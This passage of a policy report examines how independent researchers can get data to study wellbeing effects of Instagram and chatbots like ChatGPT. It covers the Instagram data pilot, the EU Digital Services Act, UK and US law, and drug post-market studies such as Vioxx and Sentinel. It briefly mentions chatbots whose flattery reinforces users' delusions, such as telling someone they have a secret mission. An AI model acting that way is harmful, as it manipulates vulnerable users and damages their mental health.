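Both sides have a point. The study assigned feeds at random, so it fairly compares the feeds that people actually had in those three months. But it would be a mistake to apply the result to the algorithm of 2019 or 2022, and a general caution does little to help readers avoid that. With a dated list of versions, like the one proposed earlier for chatbots, the team could have reported results separately for the weeks before and after the changes.

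### The Instagram pilot

In 2024 Meta and the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes more transparent research, invited proposals for studies of how Instagram affects the social and emotional health of teenagers and young adults. The Center for Open Science's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being* describes a process that kept Meta out of most decisions:

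1. Researchers sent in a one-page proposal. Four academics, whom the Center chose and nobody paid, rated it without knowing who had written it. If too many proposals were good enough, a lottery decided between them.
2. The winners wrote a full plan and, separately, a list of the data they wanted. Meta saw only the list, with the researchers' names and hypotheses removed, and answered which items it could supply.
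3. Outside reviewers judged the plan. If they and the editors accepted it, the editors committed to publishing the results whatever they turned out to be. This format, called a registered report, stops anyone from burying a disappointing finding.
4. Only then could the researchers sign an agreement with Meta and begin collecting data.

The pilot's method of joining surveys to Instagram records is just as useful for studying chatbots. Researchers recruit their own participants and give each one a code. A link in the survey takes the participant to Instagram and passes on the code. The participant then logs in and authorises Meta to share their data. Meta delivers the data, labelled with the code, to a secure data environment run by CASD, a French centre that hosts sensitive data for research. The researchers add their survey answers there and join them to the Instagram data using the code.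 According to Meta's consent form for one of the studies, the company never sees the survey answers.

For teenage participants, Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) requires consent from both the parent and the teenager, once for the study and again for the Instagram data. If participants withdraw, Meta will delete its copy of the data within 30 days, but they must separately ask the researchers to delete theirs.

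### What the pilot has delivered

The Center for Open Science expected to invite five to seven teams. Its *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* page for participants lists four studies, based at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and Adelaide. The editors had to accept a team's plan before it could collect data, so they must have accepted all four plans.

The final reports were originally due to be under review by December 2025. As of late 2026, more than two years after the call for proposals, none of the four appears to have published its results on how Instagram affects young people. The delay may have ordinary causes, such as slow recruitment or long legal negotiations, and Meta was still revising its user guide in June 2026.

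Both studies get detailed data on participants' activity, but not the posts, comments or messages themselves. Meta's *Data Point Descriptions* for the Adelaide study promises the start and end time of every session, and the time of every post view, like, comment, notification and unencrypted direct message. It also covers whether the participant followed the person who posted. The Stanford study's version adds how long people looked at each post.

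A researcher could therefore learn that a 17-year-old watched 40 short videos at two in the morning, but not whether the videos were about football or extreme dieting. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a list of message times with no text. Researchers could use that list to test whether heavy use at night predicts worse sleep, but they would need the text to study whether flattery reinforces delusions.

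Meta's guide has 11 tables of data, but none covers changes to Instagram's ranking algorithm or experiments that Meta was running on participants. The problem that complicated the 2020 studies could therefore happen again without the researchers noticing.

The data also cover a short time. Each authorisation lasts 30 days, after which researchers have to contact the participant and ask again. A year of data would take 12 authorisations. If 90% of people agreed each time the researchers went back to them, only

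0.9¹¹ ≈ 31%

would still be there at the end. The call for proposals asked for studies that could finish collecting data in about six months, so no team was likely to try. This looks like an easy thing to fix. A chatbot company could let participants authorise a full year at the start, with a monthly reminder that they can stop.

The pilot does better on the five questions about independence than either of Meta's earlier agreements. The researchers control the design and analysis, and are promised, before anyone knows the results, that their studies will be published. Meta gave the Center a grant to run the pilot, under an agreement with confidentiality provisions, but has no say over which studies go ahead. Other academics can access the data to check the published results, but not to research new questions.

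Meta still decides which data to offer researchers. It can refuse a request if, for example, the data might reveal trade secrets or affect how its products operate. Blind review makes it harder for Meta to refuse a particular critic, but Meta could still withhold an awkward kind of data from everyone.

The other weakness is the lack of research funding. According to the Center for Open Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Meta pays for 15 months of access to the secure data environment, but neither Meta nor the Center pays for the research itself, so each team had to find its own money to recruit and survey people. This protects the researchers' independence but favours small studies. A company could support larger studies without compromising that independence by paying into a fund that someone else runs.

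### How access ends

Contract terms can stop a study before it begins. In 2021 Princeton researchers gave up on a study of political advertising after months of trying to get Facebook's data. Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reports that they blamed Facebook's rigid contract. Facebook had told them that its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented it from negotiating the terms. It had also used the settlement to justify shutting out the New York University team.

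A company can also withdraw access that researchers have relied on for years. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta offered a replacement, but most newsrooms could not use it.

Neither tool could show how users were feeling. But researchers who surveyed the same people every year and recorded their posts through Twitter's interface would have lost half of their study in 2023, and waiting would not have restored it. An outcome study of a chatbot needs access that lasts at least as long as the study, and a voluntary scheme can ensure that only if the company signs a contract it can't easily leave. Companies could also withdraw chat exports wherever the law doesn't guarantee them.

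### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit over harm to children with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). It will limit under-18s to two hours a day on its apps, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop them from seeing likes on their posts (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*). In September the settlement still needed a court's approval.

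These are big changes for millions of teenagers, and nobody knows whether they will help. The settlement does not appear to provide for an independent study to find out. Even if the final terms include a compliance monitor, that person would check whether the two-hour limit works as promised, not whether teenagers sleep better or feel less lonely. Boutopoulou, who works on a UK taskforce on access to platform data, asks who will be able to establish independently whether the measures are working.

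Meta's own records couldn't show whether limits on Instagram reduce teenagers' total screen time. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, because teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Meta has a commercial reason for wanting this, but if it is right, time on Instagram could fall sharply while total screen time stayed the same. Only a study that followed teenagers across all their apps would show this.

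One-tenth of one per cent of the settlement, $17.1 million, would have paid for 17 studies at the maximum that OpenAI offers in its programme on teenagers. States that negotiate with a chatbot company in future could ask for the money and data for an independent outcome study, and have it start before the new rules take effect.

### Why consent goes further with a chatbot

Much of the data Meta withheld from the Instagram pilot was other people's content or private information. Participants can agree to share their own Instagram accounts, but the posts they viewed belong to others, and their direct messages involve other people. *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (Masiello, 2025) argues that chatbot research can avoid this problem because a chat involves only the user. Masiello's firm works for several chatbot companies, but this argument weakens one of the best excuses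 those companies could give for not sharing data.

Users mention other people in their chats, so her claim that a chat implicates nobody else is too strong. But those people are not account holders and didn't write any of the messages, so a chatbot company could let a consenting adult share the full text of both sides of a conversation, which Instagram could hardly do.

Experiments are also easier with chatbots. Most people use a chatbot alone, so researchers can change it for one person without worrying much about how their friends' chatbots behave. That avoids the main limitation of the 2020 feed experiments. Masiello also notes that a chatbot built for a study works with a single user, while researchers who build their own social network have to persuade everyone's friends to join.

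But chats are far more intimate than the Instagram pilot's data, which is mostly a list of times and counts. Someone who stole a year of a person's conversations with ChatGPT might learn about an affair, an abortion or a suicide plan, and might identify the person even with the names removed. So although a chatbot user can consent to sharing much more than an Instagram user can, the case for keeping the data in a secure environment like CASD's is also much stronger.

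## The EU's Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

Facebook could decide what data to give academics because no law required it to give them any. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, now requires the largest platforms and search engines to share non-public data with researchers approved by a national regulator. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, extended this requirement to ChatGPT, effective January 2027.

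### How ChatGPT came to count as a search engine

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The law has categories for very large online platforms, such as Facebook, and very large online search engines, but not for chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to people's queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, which Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) describes as an average for the six months to 31 March 2026.

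OpenAI will have to assess every year whether ChatGPT creates "systemic risks", reduce the risks it finds, and undergo independent audits. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, these risks include serious consequences for physical and mental wellbeing. OpenAI must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that this may be demanding for a company that updates its models so often. The assessments could give researchers OpenAI's own account of which risks it takes seriously, even if the published versions come late and leave out confidential parts.

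ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, and the Commission does not appear to have designated another. A companion app with five million European users has none of these extra duties, even if its users are strongly attached to it. A service can also lose the status. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site, and the extra duties lapsed four months later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A long study of a service near the threshold could therefore lose access to data partway through. ChatGPT is unlikely to lose the status soon, because it has more than three times the required number of users.

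### Do ordinary chats count?

To study how ChatGPT affects its users, researchers need conversations such as one in which someone talks about a lonely weekend. Such conversations usually aren't searches, unlike a request for tomorrow's train times.

The argument for including ChatGPT's chat function rests on Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which requires companies to assess risks from "their service and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function may be such a related system. They add that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions when it designated the service. The Commission also announced that it would be able to investigate "any related system" where applicable, so the chat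 function could still be covered.

It would be hard to separate the two functions anyway. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, note that ChatGPT decides for itself when to search, and they cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. The figure is probably much lower for emotional conversations. But suppose it were only 5%, and that each message had the same independent chance of triggering a search. The share of 20-message conversations with at least one search would still be

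1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the law covered only searches, OpenAI might give researchers one message from such a conversation and withhold the other 19.

One argument against classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is that the law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT doesn't search any when it answers from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that it meets the same need for information, but that is a weak argument for conversations in which the user doesn't want information. Another argument is that OpenAI's reported figure counts only people who used search.

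The Commission has treated a service's functions separately before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public. OpenAI could argue that a private chat with ChatGPT is more like a WhatsApp message than a post on a Channel. It could also argue that a "related system" is one that supports the search engine, such as the software that ranks results, and that the chat is not one because ChatGPT's search supports the chat.

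The case for including ordinary chats seems stronger than the case against. WhatsApp's users can tell a Channel from a private message, but ChatGPT may run a search in the middle of an intimate conversation without the user asking for one. OpenAI also has to assess risks to mental wellbeing, and it could hardly do so from searches alone. But Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) noted that no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI. Until one does, or the Commission states its view, OpenAI has a respectable argument for refusing researchers access to the conversations they most need to study.

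### How a request for private data works

Article 40(4) gives the right to access non-public data. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces it in full. The procedure for getting access is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), usually called the delegated act.

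1. Researchers apply through an EU website to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They can choose the one in their own country, but the one in the company's country makes the decision. For ChatGPT that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin.
2. The regulator has 80 working days to approve the application or explain why it won't. It can take longer if it gives a reason.
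3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets out the data, the deadline and the method of access. It also publishes a summary.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to reply.
5. A company that still disagrees has five working days to propose mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to choose a mediator and start, and up to 40 more to finish.

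If every step took the maximum time, the process would last 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. A team that applied on 4 January 2027 could wait until late August, even if the regulator met all its deadlines and OpenAI didn't go to court.

The company can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. According to the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal. OpenAI therefore couldn't refuse a study for fear of embarrassing results, although a company can do so under a voluntary scheme.

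The regulator also decides whether researchers must work in a secure data environment, and it would almost certainly require one for chats. Whoever runs the environment must log what researchers do, limit them to the approved data and give them enough computing power.

The delegated act's examples of data that researchers may request include the content that individual users saw, their activity histories and the results of A/B tests. Companies must also provide the documentation needed to understand the data, such as changelogs. OpenAI's chat export lacks much of this, including a record of which version of GPT-4o generated a reply in April 2025.

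The list isn't a guarantee, however. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and finds that companies tend to take the word to mean ready-made sets of anonymous totals. A team that asks for the text of conversations can expect a company to argue that "data" doesn't include it.

### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) gives researchers a second route, to data that is publicly visible on a service. They apply directly to the company, and researchers at nonprofits that aren't research organisations are also eligible. This route is simpler, but the company makes the first decision on access. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year, researchers met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data.

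This route is valuable for studying X, where most posts are public, but of little use for studying ChatGPT's effects, because nearly all chats are private. The main exception is custom GPTs, which their creators can list publicly. Researchers could count how many of these play a romantic partner, but could not learn how their users are doing.

The Commission has shown that it will enforce this part of the law. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for failures that included not giving researchers proper access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), 31 months after opening the case in December 2023.

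Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, so OpenAI has good reason to take the law seriously. But if a research team needed data in 2027 and OpenAI was not fined until 2029, the fine would come too late to help the team.

### What has happened since October 2025

The application website opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data. The roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to companies, so it seems no researcher had received data by then. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, but the applicants withdrew six.

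*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes one rejection. Their team wanted TikTok data to study paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch regulator on the day the application website opened. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions.

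Some of the failures were easy to avoid. The two universities' paperwork was not in an official language of the Irish regulator, so the team could not prove where its members worked. On more substantial points, the regulator wanted better evidence that the researchers were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. It also wanted a fuller justification for the data and period they had requested, and more detail on what they could publish without breaching data protection rules.

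Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the rejection. They treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about how later applicants will do, but it suggests that small teams without legal support will struggle.

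Two accounts from September 2026 seem to conflict on whether anyone has gained access to data under Article 40(4). On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" to study Google's AI-written search summaries. Twelve days later, Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarised a talk by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS. According to his notes, regulators had not approved any applications under Article 40(4).

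AlgorithmWatch had most likely applied and was still waiting, or it may have been approved too recently for Weller to know. Anyone can check, because a regulator has to publish a summary of every request it sends to a company. No approval appears to have been announced since, and as of early December 2026 no published study appears to use data obtained this way.

### Putting a ChatGPT study through the seven conditions

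Suppose a team in Vienna wants to find out whether heavy use of ChatGPT makes adults lonelier. It will survey 3,000 consenting users every two months for a year. It asks OpenAI for the text and times of the participants' chats, the exact model version that produced each reply, and any A/B tests that included them.

The team must first show that every member belongs to a research organisation, such as a university or a nonprofit institute. A freelance statistician would not qualify, and a professor whose employment contract is only in German might not either. The researchers don't have to be in the EU, so the Vienna team could include colleagues from Boston.

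Next, they must be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. A member who advises a rival chatbot company would be an obvious problem. It is less clear how the regulator would treat someone with an OpenAI grant for other work, so the team would be wise to explain any such tie up front. The third condition, disclosing who is funding the research, is the easiest, and Goanta and Iamnitchi's team apparently met it.

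Security would take more work. The researchers would need a language model to classify the chats, and they could hardly send such intimate text to another AI company. They would have to run an open-weight model inside the secure data environment and show in advance that the environment had enough computing power. Weller's talk also mentioned ISO 27001, an international security standard that a psychology department is unlikely to meet without its university's help.

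The application is most likely to fail on the fifth condition, that the team needs the data and isn't asking for too much. ChatGPT users can export their own chats, so the regulator may ask why the researchers don't collect them from participants. The delegated act allows researchers to request data that are available elsewhere if the other source is unreliable or unsuitable. The safest plan would be to get the text from participants and ask OpenAI only for what the export lacks, such as the exact model versions and the A/B tests. This would also avoid much of the dispute over whether the law covers ordinary chats, although OpenAI could still object that it doesn't cover records about those chats.

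The sixth condition is that the research must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or test whether the company's measures against one are working. A study of whether ChatGPT improves people's mood would probably not qualify. A study of loneliness might, but the law refers to "serious negative consequences" for wellbeing, and a tiny average change may not seem serious. The team could point out that a small share of users can be a lot of people. If 100 million people in the EU used ChatGPT each week and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, the share OpenAI reported in 2025, that would be 150,000 people.

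The team could also study one of OpenAI's safety measures, for instance by testing whether its rules against encouraging emotional reliance make people less dependent. If OpenAI's own assessment listed dependence as a systemic risk, the company would find it hard to argue that the study was unrelated to such risks.

Finally, the researchers must promise to publish their results free of charge while protecting users' privacy. They could publish averages, their code and the wording of their classifiers, but not the chats. Other approved researchers would then need their own access to check the work.

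Even if the regulator approved everything, OpenAI could say that it no longer had some of the data, such as chats that users had deleted. It could also claim that its system instructions were trade secrets. The regulator could then settle for a code that shows when the instructions changed without revealing their content, which would be enough for most outcome studies.

### Chats as health information

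The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, which companies and researchers may use only in certain circumstances. A year of someone's chats with ChatGPT could easily contain all four kinds.

This doesn't give OpenAI a general excuse to refuse. Under the delegated act, an approved request creates a legal obligation to share the data, and sharing health information counts as serving a substantial public interest. Researchers need their own legal basis, and the act refers them to the ones for work in the public interest and for scientific research. They must also show they have assessed the risks to the people in the data, for example by completing a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

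None of these legal bases requires each user's consent. In principle, a regulator could approve a study of a random sample of chats without the users' knowledge. Outsiders could use such a sample to check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are suicidal. Donated chats are less suitable for this because people in distress may be more or less willing than others to donate. But many users would be appalled to learn that strangers had read their chats. A fair compromise might be for software to classify the chats in a secure data environment and release only totals. Researchers would read just enough chats to measure the software's error rate.

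Researchers outside the EU would need a further legal arrangement before they could receive personal data. The data protection authorities have also been working out how the two laws fit together. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board adopted in final form on 17 September, advises that a company that identifies a systemic risk will probably have to carry out its own impact assessment. If OpenAI has already listed the dangers of handling a certain kind of chat, researchers who request those chats should find their own assessment easier to write.

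### The law gives access to logs, not outcomes

Under Article 40(4), a regulator can only order a company to share data, whereas a medicines regulator can order a manufacturer to carry out a new study. OpenAI can share only the data it has, which doesn't include a loneliness score for each user. To learn about users' well-being, researchers still have to recruit people, get their consent and question them.

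Researchers would then have to match each participant's answers to the right account. The Instagram pilot did this with a code that passed from the survey to Meta. The DSA doesn't plainly require OpenAI to build anything similar. But the delegated act encourages researchers to combine a company's data with other sources, and the regulator could include a matching method in its request. If OpenAI refused, the researchers would need another way to identify participants' accounts without showing OpenAI their answers.

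The right to data could still solve a problem that surveys can't solve alone, which is finding out how participants differ from everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's records show that the heaviest tenth of users make up 25% of the team's sample. Suppose also that loneliness rises by 0.3 standard deviations among these heavy users and doesn't change among the rest. The average rise in the sample would be

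0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075

but among all users it would be

0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03

The team could correct this by giving heavy users less weight in the average. The correction works only for differences that appear in OpenAI's records, so it would not account for people who felt too depressed to take part, for example. Still, no independent study has yet been able to compare its participants with all of a product's users.

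### Britain has a power it has yet to use

In the UK, which has left the EU, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write rules that require online services to give information to independent researchers. Ministers do not appear to have written any such rules yet.

In September 2026, a taskforce set out ways to improve researchers' access to social media data. After a year of work, it concluded that researchers still face significant barriers when they study subjects such as children's wellbeing (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge, who studies how digital technology affects young people's mental health, co-chaired the taskforce. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, notes that the government expects protections like those Meta agreed to in the United States to reach British teenagers.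 If those protections arrive before the rules on data access, British researchers will have missed their chance to gather company data from before the change, as happened with ChatGPT for Teens.

The taskforce focused on social media, so rules based on its work could easily leave chatbots out. The British power also depends on the Online Safety Act, which covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that a chatbot can fall under the act if it searches the web or lets users share what they make. Britain could therefore have the same argument as the EU over whether the law covers private conversations. Ministers have not written their rules yet, so they could avoid this by naming chatbots explicitly.

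### American laws order reports, not access

California has gone furthest among US states in regulating companion chatbots. Its law SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the figures.

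These reports will contain no personal information, and the law gives researchers no right to anything more. As with OpenAI's own counts of users in distress, a rise in the figures may only mean that the software has changed. The figures could help compare companies if they all counted the same way, but they won't show what happened to anyone after the referral.

The SAFE BOTS Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2025, would partly fill that gap by having the National Institutes of Health run a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for children's mental health. Four years is long enough to pick up slow changes that the existing trials would have missed. But the bill does not appear to have become law, or to require companies to give the researchers chat logs. Without the logs, the researchers would have to rely on what children and parents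 remember, or persuade families to donate their chats.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, an older proposal first introduced in the Senate in December 2022, would have required social media companies to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. It never passed, and it would probably not have covered private conversations with ChatGPT, because its definition of a platform depended on users seeing each other's content. No federal law appears to give American researchers a right to chatbot companies' data. They could join a European team and apply for it in Dublin, but only to study risks in the EU.

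## How drugs are studied after approval

Drug regulators can order a company to run a new study of its product, not just to share data it already has. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained much of this power in 2007, three years after the painkiller Vioxx left the market because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

### What the maker's trials of Vioxx showed

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which randomly assigned people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or to naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but 20 people who took it had heart attacks, compared with four who took naproxen.

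The trial's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about these three cases four and a half months before publication. The editors learned this from a memo that came out in lawsuits over Vioxx. The trial's authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a preset cut-off date, although the trial kept counting stomach problems for another month.

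Even without the missing cases, people on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen. The article presented this as a sign that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial alone could not show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective. But with the missing cases included, there were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, so if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004), which combined the results of many studies, put naproxen's protective effect at about 14%. It also found that the randomised trials up to the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack with Vioxx, and concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

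Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) on 30 September 2004 because of a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 people took either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Of those on Vioxx, 46 had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on placebo. The two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed the difference. Merck held the data, but an outside safety board reviewed the results as they came in and recommended stopping the trial.

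### A study that did not need Merck

David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, led a study of the same question without any data from Merck. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) used the records of Kaiser Permanente, which insures more than six million Californians and provides their medical care. The researchers started with 1,394,764 members who had filled a prescription for Vioxx or a similar painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Among them, they found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, meaning a heart attack that required hospital treatment or a sudden cardiac death.

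For each case, the researchers randomly chose about four other members of the same age, sex and region, called controls. They then checked which painkiller, if any, each person was taking on the day of the case. With this design, called a nested case-control study, they had to compare the detailed histories of only about 40,000 people.

On the relevant day, 68 of the people with heart disease were taking Vioxx and 126 were taking celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type. Among the controls, the numbers were 196 and 491. That gives a crude risk ratio of

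(68 / 126) / (196 / 491) ≈ 1.35

However, the celecoxib users had worse heart health to begin with, which made Vioxx look safer than it was. Adjusting for this and other differences raised the ratio to 1.59.

| Dose of Vioxx | Risk compared with celecoxib | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.59 | 1.10 to 2.32 |
| 25 mg a day or less | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| More than 25 mg a day | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |

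The last interval is very wide because only ten of the people with heart disease were taking a high dose. Even a study that starts with 1.4 million people can run short of cases when few of them use a product heavily.

Graham's team could do this work because Kaiser, not Merck, held the prescription and hospital records, so Merck could not refuse access or choose which patients to include. Kaiser and the FDA paid for the study, but their managers had no say in its design or analysis. One author disclosed that he had advised both Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, and lawyers suing over Vioxx. Other researchers could look for the same effect in another insurer's records.

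Kaiser's records lacked reliable information on smoking and low-dose aspirin, either of which could have confounded the results, so the researchers telephoned a random sample of the controls, and 817 answered. Smoking and aspirin use did not differ significantly between people on different painkillers. Chatbot researchers could likewise fill gaps in company records by asking a sample of users about their lives offline.

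Graham and colleagues also estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. For this they used the risks from Merck's trials, which were twice the normal risk at standard doses and five times at high doses. High doses made up 17.6% of prescriptions. Using the lower risks from their own study would multiply the estimate by about

(0.824 × 0.47 + 0.176 × 2.58) / (0.824 × 1 + 0.176 × 4) ≈ 0.55

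which gives roughly 48,000 to 77,000 cases. That is still an enormous harm.

The study came too late to prevent any of it. It used records through December 2001, but the FDA first posted a version of the results in November 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Researchers had been able to use insurers' records for years, but nobody was required to keep checking them.

### Ordering a company to do a study

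The 2007 law required the FDA to set up a system for monitoring drugs already on sale, and it let the FDA order companies to study them. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives three grounds for an order: to assess a known serious risk, to assess signs of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest there may be one. The FDA can issue the order when it approves a drug, or later if it learns something new about the drug's safety.

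Evidence for a possible risk can come from sources including trials, published research and reports of side effects. Under the US law (published on govinfo), serious harm can include a lasting or substantial disruption of someone's ability to live normally. If a similar law covered chatbots, a suicide attempt would clearly count as serious, but a small rise in loneliness probably would not.

A company that misses the schedule without good cause breaks the law. The FDA can seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation, or up to $10 million in a single proceeding if the company persists. These fines are small compared with the earnings of a drug that brings in billions, but the company can also lose the right to sell the drug.

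Even so, many studies run late. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 1,636 required studies that were open on 30 September 2024, including some required under other laws, such as studies in children. Of these, 489 (30%) were behind schedule or had stopped early. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, emphasizes the other 70%, but more than half of those were not yet due to start.

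Outcomes are clearer for older studies. Of the 316 studies the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had completed 112 to its satisfaction by September 2024. Another 75 were late, and the FDA had released companies from 64, for example because a study was no longer feasible. Some of the delays may be reasonable, since the FDA counts a study as late even if it has given the company more time. Companies also failed to send 101 of the 750 progress reports due in fiscal year 2024.

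The law can make a company study a risk that it might prefer not to investigate. But a legal order does not make the study independent, because the company normally pays for the work and chooses who does it.

### Why reports of side effects have no denominator

The FDA also collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, so, as with the Human Line Project, nobody knows what share of cases gets reported. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate the risk of a side effect from the reports alone.

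Reports are especially poor at revealing an increase in a common condition. Graham's team found about 3.5 cases of serious heart disease per 1,000 painkiller users per year. If a million such people took a harmless pill for a year, about 3,500 would still develop serious heart disease. A doctor who saw one of these patients would have no particular reason to blame the pill, even if it had raised the total to 5,000.

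Reports work better when the harm is rare and closely tied to the product. If a chatbot tells someone that they have a secret mission and they come to believe it, the link is obvious, which is why the accounts sent to the Human Line Project are useful. Reports work less well for loneliness and depression because, as with heart disease, many people would suffer from them anyway.

Researchers can still use reports to decide what to study. In January 2024 the FDA was evaluating reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking Wegovy and other GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. To find out whether the drugs were responsible, it used the monitoring system that Congress had ordered in 2007.

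### How a Sentinel query works

That system, Sentinel, has been fully operational since 2016. Congress required it to cover at least 100 million people, but the FDA does not hold their records. Insurers and other health organisations, known as data partners, keep the data, and the FDA gets its answers through distributed queries. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes the procedure:

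1. Each data partner converts its records into a shared format, the Sentinel Common Data Model, so that the same program can find a prescription or a hospital stay in any partner's files.
2. The FDA designs a study with Sentinel's operations centre, which turns it into a program and sends it to the partners.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers, behind its own firewall.
4. The partners send back results without names or other identifying details, and the centre passes the combined results to the FDA.

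For the GLP-1 study, the FDA compared people with type 2 diabetes who had just started a GLP-1 drug with people who had just started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. This comparison is better than one with the general population because both groups had the same disease and had recently needed a new treatment. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the study covered 2,243,138 patients between October 2015 and September 2023. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the FDA found no increase in intentional self-harm with GLP-1 drugs.

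The centre has to combine the partners' results carefully. For example, one insurer's members might have a much higher risk of self-harm than another's and also be more likely to take the new drug.

| | New drug: cases / person-years | Older drug: cases / person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 50 / 100,000 | 150 / 300,000 |
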